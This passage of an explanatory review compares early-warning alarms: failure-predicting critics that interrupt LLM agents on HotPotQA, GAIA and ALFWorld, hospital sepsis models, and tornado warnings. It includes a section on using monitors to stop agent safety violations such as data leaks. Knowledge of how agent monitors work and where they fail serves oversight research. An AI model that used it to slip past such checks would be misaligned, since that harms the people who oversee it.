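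Within a single pilot, the condition only restates that $C$ is larger than $B$. It becomes a prediction when someone applies the pilot's $r$ and $d$ to new tasks. On the full set of 202 ALFWorld tasks, where the agent failed 94% of the time, the pilot's rates predict a gain of about 8 points, but the measured gains were only 1.1 to 2.8 points. The pilot's estimate of $d$ was imprecise because the agent succeeded on only 11% of 50 tasks, which left about five successes per pass that could be disrupted.

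Some recoveries and disruptions are also due to chance, since an agent that attempts a task twice without a critic may succeed once and fail once. This inflates both $r$ and $d$ but on average does not change the difference between $C$ and $B$.

### Three agents on three benchmarks

The main experiments used two interventions. One, called rollback, undoes the agent's last action and lets it try again. The other leaves the action in place and adds a warning that the critic predicts failure. The critic intervened when its estimated risk exceeded 0.6, at most three times per task. Vasudev and colleagues tested each intervention with both raw and calibrated risk estimates. Besides ALFWorld, they used the HotPotQA question set and GAIA, which tests general assistants on web and tool use.

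| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
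| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

No version improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. The only statistically significant gain is Qwen's 2.8 points on ALFWorld (p-value 0.014). Vasudev and colleagues treat this gain as evidence only of the effect's direction, because their test could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more. It is also the best result from four versions, which makes it more likely to be due to chance. MiniMax's losses are far too large to be due to chance.

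Changing the threshold did not eliminate the loss. For Qwen on HotPotQA, the best of six thresholds gave 54%, compared with 57% without a critic. Interrupting at random steps, as often as the critic did, gave 49%, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold. The critic's accuracy therefore added about two points over random interruptions, but interrupting the agent lowered the result by more than that.

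A critic may score high on accuracy while detecting little about the run in progress. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) studied 3,492 runs in which seven models tried to fix software bugs. Predictors that read the run so far gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one with a probability of about 0.62. A predictor based only on the share of other models that failed on the same bug reached 0.92. Nearly all the comparisons behind such a figure are between runs on different tasks, so a critic can do well by recognising hard tasks. Nobody has checked how much of the 0.94 comes from this, but the test data covered only 21 tasks.

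### Why one agent lost so much more

MiniMax's success rate fell from 64.0% to 38.5% with the least harmful version of the critic, which therefore made roughly 40% or more of its otherwise successful runs fail. GLM-4.7 had no net loss with one version of the same critic.

Vasudev and colleagues attribute part of the difference to calibration, which cut the number of interventions by 71% for GLM and by only 3% for MiniMax. But without calibration, GLM and MiniMax received similar numbers of interventions, averaging 2.50 and 2.78 per task, and rollback still left GLM at 70.3% on HotPotQA and MiniMax at 38.0%. The agents' reactions to the interventions must therefore explain most of the gap.

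With the critic, the share of MiniMax's HotPotQA runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, as repeated rollbacks used up its steps. The same thing happened in a Qwen run on the question of which "Roseanne" star appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen answered correctly at once without the critic. With the critic, an alarm at the first step made it search instead, the search set off another alarm, and it ran out of steps without answering.

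More detailed warnings had opposite effects on two agents. When the agent's own model added an explanation to the alarm, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, which was still below its 57.0% without the critic. MiniMax's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

The paper also gives $r$ and $d$ for each agent, pooled over HotPotQA and GAIA, but these conflict with the success rates, which are the safer evidence. GLM's pooled counts are 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would be a clear gain, yet its success rate rose on neither benchmark.

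All the disruptions that Vasudev and colleagues found were on tasks the agent would have solved within its first two steps, so the harm came from the earliest alarms, which have the longest lead time. When interventions were allowed only after step 5, Qwen lost less performance on HotPotQA, with a success rate of 53%. On ALFWorld, the same delay removed the critic's benefit. Rollback succeeded on 4.3% of tasks with the delay and 6.9% or 7.9% without the delay, compared with 5.8% with no critic. Delaying interventions therefore helps when good runs finish quickly, but not when the agent needs early correction.

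### The limit for a perfect critic

A perfect critic would intervene only on runs that were going to fail, so $d$ would be zero and the gain would be $p\,r$. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this gain for rollback on HotPotQA at 7.7 percentage points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Dividing these gains by the failure rates gives recovery rates of 18%, 16% and 11%, so undoing an action rarely saved the run even when every alarm was right.

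Running each task twice in full and having a perfect judge pick the better result would add 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points without interrupting the first run.

These limits apply to rollback, and another intervention can do better with equally imperfect alarms. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped a coding agent when their monitor raised an alarm and restarted it on the same problem, with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 25% of successful runs. Restarting from scratch raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. Offering the new run the old run's code edits, to use or ignore, raised it to 71.8%. The alarms were the same in both cases, so the extra five points came from the intervention. Shi and Assunção see the plain restart's poor result as consistent with their own finding, because an alarm that picks out hard problems picks out those that a second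 attempt seldom solves.

### Early alarms and late evidence

Early alarms also have less evidence behind them. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, asked three language models to read complete failed runs and rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. The runs came from three sets of dialogues and two sets of agent tasks, including ALFWorld. Only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns received a high rating, and the first highly rated turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the run. These ratings rely on hindsight, so a monitor may find subtler signs earlier. Still, they suggest many early alarms are based more on the type of task than on anything the agent has done.

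Baidya and colleagues trained an alarm whose balance between accuracy and earliness an operator can change after training. The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines what the alarm tries to maximise:

$$\alpha\times\text{accuracy}-(1-\alpha)\times\text{delay}$$

The alarm is trained on many values of $\alpha$ and learns when to fire for each. The operator can then choose a low value for earlier alarms or a high value for more accurate ones, whereas the competing learned alarms had to be refitted for each balance between earliness and accuracy. Raising $\alpha$ generally delayed the alarms on all five data sets. The highest accuracy at any setting ranged from 77.5% on persuasion dialogues to 94.3% on ALFWorld.

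Their measure of earliness leaves out misses, although they checked detection rates separately. The formula treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. They note that a safety-critical system may prefer earlier alarms, but they did not test the effects of any intervention. To choose $\alpha$ for a particular agent, an operator would still need to know $r$ and $d$ at several settings.

An agent's own forecast of failure also tends to come late. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded runs by five models on puzzles, web searches, software bugs and warehouse management, then replayed each run one turn at a time and asked the same model how much more of its budget it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. On runs that failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the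 last 20% of the run.

Even so, stopping a run at the first answer of "impossible" saved 28% to 64% of the tokens (units of text a model processes) spent on failed runs. These savings look too large for alarms that come so late. The likely explanation is that a single answer of "impossible" triggers the rule, even if the model returns to "feasible" at the next turn.

The same rule lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. Stopping without a restart has a recovery rate of zero, so it can't raise the success rate and only saves computation. Lin and colleagues report that 2.2% to 6.6% of the answers on successful runs were wrongly "impossible". This rate is per turn, so the rate per run could be higher.

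### Measuring the gain from each possible action

The rates $r$ and $d$ are averages over whole tasks, so they don't show which alarms are worth acting on. Two agents may both have an 80% risk of failure, but a stronger model could rescue one, while the other is beyond help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the advantage of an intervention $i$ after history $h$ as

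$$\tau_i(h)=Q_i(h)-Q_{\text{continue}}(h)$$

where $Q$ is the expected value of the outcome minus the costs of getting there. A failure predictor estimates only how badly continuing would go.

They measured the advantage on ALFWorld by replaying a run to a chosen moment and trying each action from there, much as the CSIRO researchers did with their simulated robots. The agent could continue, hand the task to an expert or quit. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed together at every level of risk, so no threshold on predicted risk could separate them.

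Zhang and colleagues then trained two predictors with the same inputs and model type, one to predict whether the agent would fail and the other to predict the value of handing over. On a scale where success is worth 1 and failure −1, choosing actions with the failure predictor gave results that averaged 0.513 below the best available action, compared with 0.094 below for the handover predictor.

In a live test on 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the branched runs handed over 35% of the tasks to the expert, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and succeeded on 45%, while one that acted on predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. But the benefit depends on having a useful intervention. On HotPotQA, where the only help was to ask the same model to check its work, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

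Zhang and colleagues don't quite measure what each extra step of warning is worth, though this method could. In the "continue" branch, the agent works to the end without further help, so the advantage of intervening now is measured against never intervening. To choose a lead time, an operator would need to compare intervening now with intervening a few steps later, when the evidence is better.

### When the failure is a safety violation

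All these experiments count failed tasks, and some failures, such as a wrong answer to a trivia question, do little harm. As with the robots, a more harmful failure, such as a leak of customer data, would justify many more false alarms.

Suppose 1% of runs would end in a violation, and the critic prevents 12% of these violations. Suppose it also spoils 40% of the good runs, as it did for MiniMax on HotPotQA. In 1,000 runs, it would prevent 1.2 violations and spoil 396 tasks, so it is worthwhile if a violation is at least 330 times as bad as a spoiled task. A serious data leak could easily be that bad. If each alarm instead stopped the run permanently, and this prevented 90% of the violations while spoiling as many tasks, a violation would need to be at least 44 times as bad.

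MiniMax's unanswered questions are failures in the results table, but they may be good outcomes for safety, because an agent that sends nothing has not leaked any information. An intervention that rarely rescues a task may therefore be very good at preventing harm. This assumes that spoiled runs are harmless, though, and an agent that changes its approach after a false alarm could cause a violation that would not otherwise have happened.

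None of these studies measured how often an intervention prevents a violation, and a pilot of ordinary tasks would reveal little about it. If violations occur in 1% of tasks, a 50-task pilot has only about a 40% chance of containing even one. The operator can use such a pilot to estimate how many good runs the critic spoils, but has to stage tasks in which the agent is likely to commit a violation to estimate how many the critic prevents.

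## Sepsis alarms in hospitals: warning before the clinicians already know

Hospital alarms go to a doctor or nurse who may already suspect the problem, whereas in most of the robot and agent experiments, software responded to the alarm. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues and organs. Hundreds of US hospitals run software that scores each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. Researchers have linked each hour of delay in treatment to a rise of roughly 4% to 8% in mortality. But an alarm can come hours before sepsis formally begins and still reach a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics.

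### Choosing the hour when sepsis begins

No single test marks the start of sepsis, so researchers reconstruct it from the patient's records. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data*, set a rule for the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2019, a public competition to predict sepsis in intensive-care patients. The rule uses two times. One is when clinicians first acted on a suspected infection, by taking a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) or giving intravenous antibiotics. The other is when the patient's SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, worsened by two points. Onset is the earlier of the two:

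$$t_{\text{sepsis}}=\min(t_{\text{suspicion}},\,t_{\text{SOFA}})$$

A patient counts as having sepsis only if the organ failure comes no more than 24 hours before the suspicion of infection or 12 hours after it.

Suppose a doctor takes a blood culture at 10:00 and the patient's organs start to fail at 16:00. The challenge's rule puts onset at 10:00, while a rule that uses the later sign would put it at 16:00. An alarm at 9:00 has a lead of one hour under the first rule and seven hours under the second.

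Under the challenge's rule, onset never comes after the first culture or antibiotic order, so an alarm before onset also comes before those orders. If the rule instead requires both signs before marking onset, clinicians can place their first orders hours before the official onset, so an alarm can come before onset but after those orders.

### How the PhysioNet score prices an alarm

Each program in the challenge had to predict "sepsis" or "no sepsis" for every hour of a patient's stay. For a patient who develops sepsis, a positive prediction scores highest, at 1.0 points, six hours before onset. The score falls to zero at 12 hours before onset and at 3 hours after it. A positive prediction more than 12 hours before onset loses 0.05 points. A negative prediction carries no penalty until six hours before onset, after which the penalty grows, reaching 2.0 points per hour at three hours after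 onset. For a patient who never develops sepsis, each hourly false alarm loses 0.05 points.

The table applies these rewards and penalties to alarms that stay on once raised, assuming that the values change linearly between the stated points. It counts hours up to three hours after onset.

| Patient | Alarm | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | From 24 hours before onset | 6.9 |
| Sepsis | From 12 hours before onset | 7.5 |
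| Sepsis | From 6 hours before onset | 5.0 |
| Sepsis | From the hour of onset | −2.7 |
| Sepsis | Never | −10.0 |
| No sepsis | On for 24 hours | −1.2 |
| No sepsis | Never | 0 |

The alarm raised six hours early scores 1.0 in its first hour and a little less in each later hour, for a total of 5.0. The alarm raised at onset loses 3.3 points for five earlier hours without an alarm, then scores only 0.7. The false alarm loses 0.05 points in each of its 24 hours.

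Reyna and colleagues add up the scores of all patients and rescale the total:

$$U_{\text{normalised}}=\frac{U_{\text{total}}-U_{\text{no predictions}}}{U_{\text{optimal}}-U_{\text{no predictions}}}$$

A perfect program scores 1 and one that never raises an alarm scores 0. For the single patient with sepsis in the table, the alarm six hours ahead scores (5 + 10)/(7.5 + 10), or 0.86, and the alarm at onset scores 0.42.

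Reyna and colleagues report in their conference paper that the winning team scored 0.360 overall. A program that detected every case exactly at onset, with no false alarms, would have scored at least 0.42. The winning score therefore doesn't prove that the team's program gave useful early warning, because a program can earn many points by detecting sepsis that has already begun.

The score has two advantages over a mean lead time. It penalizes missed cases, so a program cannot improve its score by missing the hard ones. It also penalizes false alarms on the same scale, so it can be used to rank programs that trade warning time against false alarms differently.

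To do this, the score has to set how bad each error is. The worst hour of silence loses as many points as 40 hours of false alarm. Raising the alarm six hours ahead gains 15 points over silence, enough to offset 12.5 false alarms that each last a day. Under this scoring, such alarms would be worthwhile with a precision of only about 7%. The penalty for very early alarms is also so small that an alarm 24 hours ahead scores higher than one at the supposedly ideal six hours. In the journal article on the challenge, Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020) say that each hospital can choose values that suit its own preferences.

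A hospital considering a monitor needs separate performance figures as well as an overall score. The model in *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024) had a normalised score of 0.494, but the researchers also tracked the share of patients flagged, the false positives and the median lead time to judge how staff could best use it.

The challenge also tested the programs at a hospital system whose data the teams had never seen. All five top teams scored below zero there, between −0.042 and −0.156, so raising no alarms would have scored higher. The winner had scored 0.433 and 0.434 at the two familiar systems. The teams' order hardly changed between hospitals on a standard measure of how well programs rank patients, which uses no threshold. One possible explanation is that the programs still ranked patients reasonably well but their thresholds didn't suit the new hospital.

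### Epic's first model and what clinicians already knew

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. It detected 33% of sepsis cases and falsely flagged 17% of the other patients, with a precision of 12%, according to the summary in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. Clinicians would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. These rates imply that the model flagged about 18% of all patients, or roughly 7,000 people.

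Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after clinicians had begun to act. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. As signs that clinicians had recognised it, they took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which measures a chemical that often rises in sepsis. They then scored the same model on three sets of predictions:

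| Predictions counted | Ranking score | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The ranking score is the probability that the model rates a patient with sepsis above one without, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the last row, a flagged patient was about as likely to develop sepsis as any other patient in the hospital, since the precision was close to the base rate.

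The Epic model's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score. Kamran and colleagues compared it with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no current orders. The simple model's ranking score fell from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for predictions made before treatment, a smaller drop than Epic's. Some of Epic's drop therefore seems to come from having less data early in a stay, and some from losing the information in clinicians' orders.

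The last row may slightly understate the model's performance. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score from the period they counted. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, and most had treatment orders earlier, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. If the researchers counted most of those longer stays, patients without sepsis had many more chances to reach a high score. *RESCUE* had a similar problem with runs of different lengths, although there the difference made the monitors look better.

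### Lead over onset and lead over the clinician

In 84.8% of the sepsis cases that Kamran and colleagues studied, at least one treatment sign came before the patient met the formal criteria. A sepsis alarm therefore has two lead times, linked by

$$L_{\text{clinician}}=L_{\text{onset}}-(t_{\text{onset}}-t_{\text{first order}})$$

Suppose a doctor takes a blood culture at 13:00, the alarm sounds at 14:00 and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis at 19:00. The alarm sounded five hours before onset, but an hour after the doctor took the culture. A study that reports only the lead time before onset would count the alarm as a success, although the doctor learned little from it.

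In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the formal onset of sepsis (95% interval 5.3 to 8.8). For cases like these, a model would need to warn more than seven hours before onset to alert clinicians before they wanted to treat. The participants knew they were reading about possible illness and had no other patients to look after, so real decisions may come later.

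An alarm that comes after the first order can sometimes still help. A doctor may have ordered a lactate test hours ago and not yet looked at the result, or may have suspected an infection without giving antibiotics. The alarm then works as a reminder, and its useful lead time is the time until treatment would have started without the alarm. If treatment has already started, the alarm usually can't speed it up.

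### Epic's revised model at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025, according to the company, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each system so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases. They counted the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as the moment clinicians recognised sepsis.

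| Health system | Precision | Median lead over onset | Median lead over clinicians | Cases that began in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 13% | 7.3 h | 7.1 h | 38.9% |
| Oregon | 26% | 10.3 h | 3.4 h | 44.2% |
| Emory | 25% | 1.9 h | 1.4 h | 71.5% |
| MetroHealth | 20% | 4.2 h | 3.2 h | 60.3% |

The 10.3 hours for Oregon may be a mistake, because the paper's text gives the identical figure as a time from arrival to onset.

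The new version does much better than the old one at predicting sepsis before clinicians act. Its ranking score was between 0.82 and 0.92 when Wong and colleagues counted predictions up to onset, and fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when they counted only those up to the clinicians' first order. The median lead over clinicians was more than an hour at every site. In Oregon, however, the lower quartile was 0.0 hours, so about a quarter of the alarms counted as correct gave clinicians practically no warning.

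As in the GPU study, these medians leave out the missed cases. At Michigan, the model detected 60% of cases, half of them at least 7.3 hours before onset, so 30% of all cases tested had that much warning. Wong and colleagues also excluded some patients who met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers the detection rate from 60% to 42%, and the share of cases with at least 7.3 hours of warning from 30% to 21%.

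Michigan had the longest lead, 7.3 hours, but the lowest precision and ranking score. Emory had the shortest lead and one of the highest ranking scores. Many Emory patients were already ill when they arrived, and half of the cases there met the criteria within 3.7 hours of arrival. An alarm can only go off after the patient arrives, so Emory's leads had to be short. Sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay leaves more time for a warning but is also harder to predict.

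The threshold that gave 60% detection also ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alarms than it expected. Mismatched thresholds may also be what went wrong for the programs in the PhysioNet challenge.

A more serious problem is that the alarms were live during the study. Suppose an alarm sounds at 9:00, a nurse checks the patient, and a doctor orders a blood culture at 10:30. The data would show a lead of 1.5 hours over the clinicians even if the alarm was the only reason for the order, in which case the lead is just the staff's response time. The alarm may still have been useful, but it could also have been false and led to tests and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis.

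Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version went live, and the hospitals had already been using the old version's alarms. These facts make a large distortion of the sepsis rate less likely, but they do not show when clinicians would have acted without an alarm.

### Whether the alarms save lives

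The best-known favourable results come from TREWS, a sepsis alarm developed at Johns Hopkins University. In 2022, Adams and colleagues published a prospective study of it at five hospitals. The study covered more than 590,000 patient visits, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. Its main analysis included 6,877 patients with sepsis. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alarm within three hours. The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies mortality of about 14.3% rather than 17.6%. If the prompt response caused the whole difference, every 30 such responses would save about one life.

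But nobody assigned the prompt responses at random. A clinician who already suspects sepsis can confirm the alarm at once, and would probably have treated the patient early without it. Clear cases are also easier to confirm, and a well-staffed ward may both answer alarms faster and give better care. Clinicians may also respond fastest to the sickest patients, which would bias the comparison the other way. The adjustment accounts for these differences only as far as the hospital records capture them.

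The comparison is also between faster and slower responses to an alarm, so every patient in it had one. Even if a fast response saves lives, the alarm may have added little to what the clinicians already knew. To measure what it added, researchers would have to compare similar patients with and without the alarm.

The time saved gives a rough check on the size of the effect. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* reports that a related study of TREWS, by Henry and colleagues (2022), linked the system to antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner. If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4% to 8%, saving 1.85 hours would lower it by about 7% to 13%. The reported reduction of 18.7% is higher, though its interval of 9.4% to 27.0% overlaps with this range. Other parts of the response may explain the difference, or patients whose alarms received a fast response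 may have been more likely to survive from the start. The hourly figure also comes from observational studies, so it could have similar biases.

Randomised evidence is scarcer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review of alarms in emergency care, found that only 3 of its 11 studies measured what happened to patients or their treatment after the alarms went live. One was a trial in Thailand that assigned groups of patients to care with or without a machine-learning alarm. With the alarm, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. By three hours, the difference was about 5.5 percentage points.

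This trial avoids the problem of choosing an onset time by directly measuring whether patients got treatment sooner. For every 100 patients with sepsis, about eight more received antibiotics within the first hour. The survival benefit should be much smaller, since most of these eight would have received antibiotics a little later anyway.

### Alarms that nobody answers

False alarms take up staff time and can lead to unnecessary antibiotics. They may also cause alert fatigue, in which people who get many false alarms start to ignore true ones too. Public tornado warnings raise the same concern. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the alarms from Epic's model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

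If staff acknowledged true and false alarms equally often, and the model detected 33% of cases as in the 2021 test, about 4% of sepsis patients would have had an acknowledged alarm. That estimate combines figures from different hospitals and probably understates the care patients received, because a nurse may see an alarm, check the patient and never click the button. Staff may also ignore an alarm because they are already treating the patient. The 13% acknowledgement rate comes from a single health system and does not show how many alarms staff would have answered if more had been correct. It is therefore weak evidence that false alarms caused the low response, although staff have little reason to hurry when only 12% of alarms are correct.

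There is also no agreed limit on how many false alarms are acceptable. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work that suggests a precision of about 60%, or two false alarms for every three correct ones. Under the PhysioNet scoring, about 12 false alarms for each correct one would be acceptable in the example above, nearly 20 times as many. Epic's revised model, with 3 to 7 false alarms per correct one, would meet the PhysioNet standard but fall far short of 60% precision.

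The number of false alarms also depends on how long sepsis has to develop before an alarm counts as false. The revised model scores each patient every 15 minutes. Using the same scores and threshold throughout, Wong and colleagues calculated that staff at Michigan would have to check 69 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within 4 hours, 35 for sepsis within 12 hours and 8 for sepsis at any time during the stay. A nurse who expects to find a patient about to deteriorate will regard most of these alarms as false, while a team that only wants a list of patients to watch may find them useful.

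Wong and colleagues also simulated a rule that silences further alarms about a patient for eight hours after the first. It greatly reduced the number of alarms but left precision low. They suggest that a bedside nurse or a team meeting could separate true alarms from false ones before anyone starts treatment. Such a check would reduce unnecessary antibiotics but use up some of the lead time, and at Emory the median lead over clinicians was only 1.4 hours.

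## Tornado warnings and what people do with them

A tornado warning reaches thousands of people, and each decides whether to take shelter. In the United States, about three in four warnings have been false alarms. National Weather Service (NWS) warning records go back to 1986. They show what happened when forecasters became more reluctant to warn, and researchers have used them to test whether false alarms make later tornadoes deadlier.

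### How the NWS scores a warning

A forecaster outlines the threatened area on a map and states when the warning expires. Under the National Weather Service's *Verification* (2011), a warning is correct if a confirmed tornado occurs inside that area before the warning expires. If a tornado touches down a mile outside the area, or five minutes after the warning ends, the warning is a false alarm.

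The NWS then checks whether a warning was in effect at each minute of the tornado. A tornado that lasts from 1:00 to 1:05 has six of these points, and if a warning covers only the first two, the NWS counts 33.3% of the tornado as warned. The official detection rate is the average of these percentages over all tornadoes. To calculate lead time, the NWS assigns each warned minute the time since the warning went out and each unwarned minute a zero. It averages these values over each tornado, then over all tornadoes in the year, so a tornado with no warning counts as zero.

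However, the method can give a late warning a positive lead time. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Texas tornado that was on the ground for 16 minutes. The warning came 7 minutes after it touched down, yet its official lead time was +2.65 minutes. The ten warned minutes had leads of 0 to 9 minutes, which add up to 45, and dividing that by the tornado's 17 points gives 2.65. A positive figure makes sense for people near the end of the track, who did get some warning, but not for those near the start.

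The government's public dashboard still described the older measure, the time from the warning to touchdown. Bewley and colleagues found that the official average since 2017 was 0.85 minutes, or 12%, higher than the average measured to touchdown. That implies an official average of about 8 minutes and a touchdown average of about 7.

The NWS reports a false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that were false. A false-alarm rate would also require the number of occasions when forecasters gave no warning and no tornado came. Nobody can count these occasions, because a forecaster could warn any area at any minute. To calculate a rate, *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) assumes that tornadoes occur in 10% of the situations in which forecasters consider a warning.

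Suppose forecasters warn of 660 out of 1,000 tornadoes in advance and raise 1,980 false alarms. If each correct warning covers one tornado, the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that are false, is 75% regardless of the number of quiet situations. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of quiet situations that get a warning, depends on that number. It is 22% under the assumption that tornadoes make up 10% of situations, but about 10% if they make up 5% and about 50% if they make up 20%.

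### More warnings, not earlier ones

Brooks and Correia studied the years 1986 to 2016 and counted a tornado as detected only if the warning came before touchdown. The last column below is the product of the previous two. It gives the mean lead time across all tornadoes, counting those without a warning before touchdown as zero.

| Years | Warned in advance | Mean lead when warned in advance | Mean lead over all tornadoes |
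|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1990 | 27% | 18.8 min | 5.0 min |
| 2002–2011 | 67% | 18.8 min | 12.6 min |
| 2012–2016 | 53% | 15.6 min | 8.3 min |

The 18.8 minutes is the average for 1986 to 2011, during which the yearly figures showed no significant trend. The mean lead time over all tornadoes more than doubles between the first two rows because forecasters warned of more tornadoes, not because they warned earlier. Since that mean counts misses as zero, it cannot distinguish earlier warnings from more frequent ones. Brooks and Correia therefore report the detection rate and the lead time for detected tornadoes separately.

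The false-alarm ratio fell slowly over the same years and was about 75% by 2008–2011. In 2012, detection, lead time and the false-alarm ratio all dropped. The share of tornadoes with advance warning fell from 70% in 2011 to 63% in 2012 and 47% in 2014. Forecasters also issued warnings after touchdown more often, for 12.4% of tornadoes in 2012–2016, compared with 8.5% in 2011.

Brooks and Correia link the change to calls for fewer false alarms that followed the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one in Joplin, Missouri. Forecasters who wait for stronger evidence issue fewer warnings, and some of those come later, as the theory of quickest change detection predicts.

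The usual length of a warning also fell from 45 minutes to 30. Unless the forecaster renewed it, a warning issued 35 minutes before a tornado would now expire before the tornado and count as a false alarm. Shorter warnings can therefore explain part of the fall in detection and lead time. But shorter warnings alone should have raised the false-alarm ratio, so its fall suggests that forecasters had also raised their threshold for issuing one.

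### Separating skill from threshold

Brooks and Correia use signal detection theory to separate a change in forecasters' skill from a change in their threshold for warning. In their model, each situation gives the forecaster some amount of evidence for a tornado. The amounts follow one bell curve when a tornado is coming and another, centred lower, when none is. The forecaster warns whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Because the curves overlap, any threshold produces some misses and some false alarms.

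Skill is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, this distance is

$$D' = z(d)-z(f)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Moving the threshold changes $d$ and $f$ together and leaves $D'$ the same. Better radar or better science pulls the curves apart and raises $D'$.

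The table applies this model to 1,000 tornadoes and 9,000 other situations. The first row uses the detection rate and false-alarm ratio of about 2008–2011. The second uses the lower average detection rate of 2012–2016, with false alarms calculated at the same skill. The third shows the skill forecasters would have needed to get the second row's false-alarm ratio without detecting fewer tornadoes.

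| Case | $D'$ | Warned in advance | False alarms | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 1.18 | 660 | 1,980 | 75% |
| Higher threshold, same skill | 1.18 | 530 | 1,200 | 69% |
| Greater skill, same detection | 1.38 | 660 | 1,500 | 69% |

Raising the threshold lowers detection by 13 percentage points and the false-alarm ratio by about 6. Brooks and Correia also calculate that detection should change about twice as much as the false-alarm ratio, and find that the changes after 2012 fit this pattern. They conclude that skill stayed about the same and the threshold rose. The assumed 10% share of tornadoes affects the exact values of $D'$ but not this conclusion.

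They have no direct record of what forecasters were thinking, so they also looked for other explanations. Tornadoes were similar in strength and duration before and after 2012, and the small change in strength explains less than a tenth of the fall in detection. Years with few major outbreaks, like those after 2011, would normally bring more misses and more false alarms, yet the false-alarm ratio fell. Severe thunderstorm warnings, which had no similar push to cut false alarms, hardly changed in 2012. This comparison is the most convincing, because a general change in storms or forecasting methods should have affected both kinds of warning.

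The NWS now aims for a detection rate of at least 72%, a mean lead time of at least 13 minutes and a false-alarm ratio of at most 71%. Bewley and colleagues report that the agency met its false-alarm goal in 9 of the 12 years starting in fiscal 2011 but consistently missed its goals for detection and lead time. Brooks and Correia recommend setting goals for detection and false alarms together, because at a fixed level of skill, improving one worsens the other.

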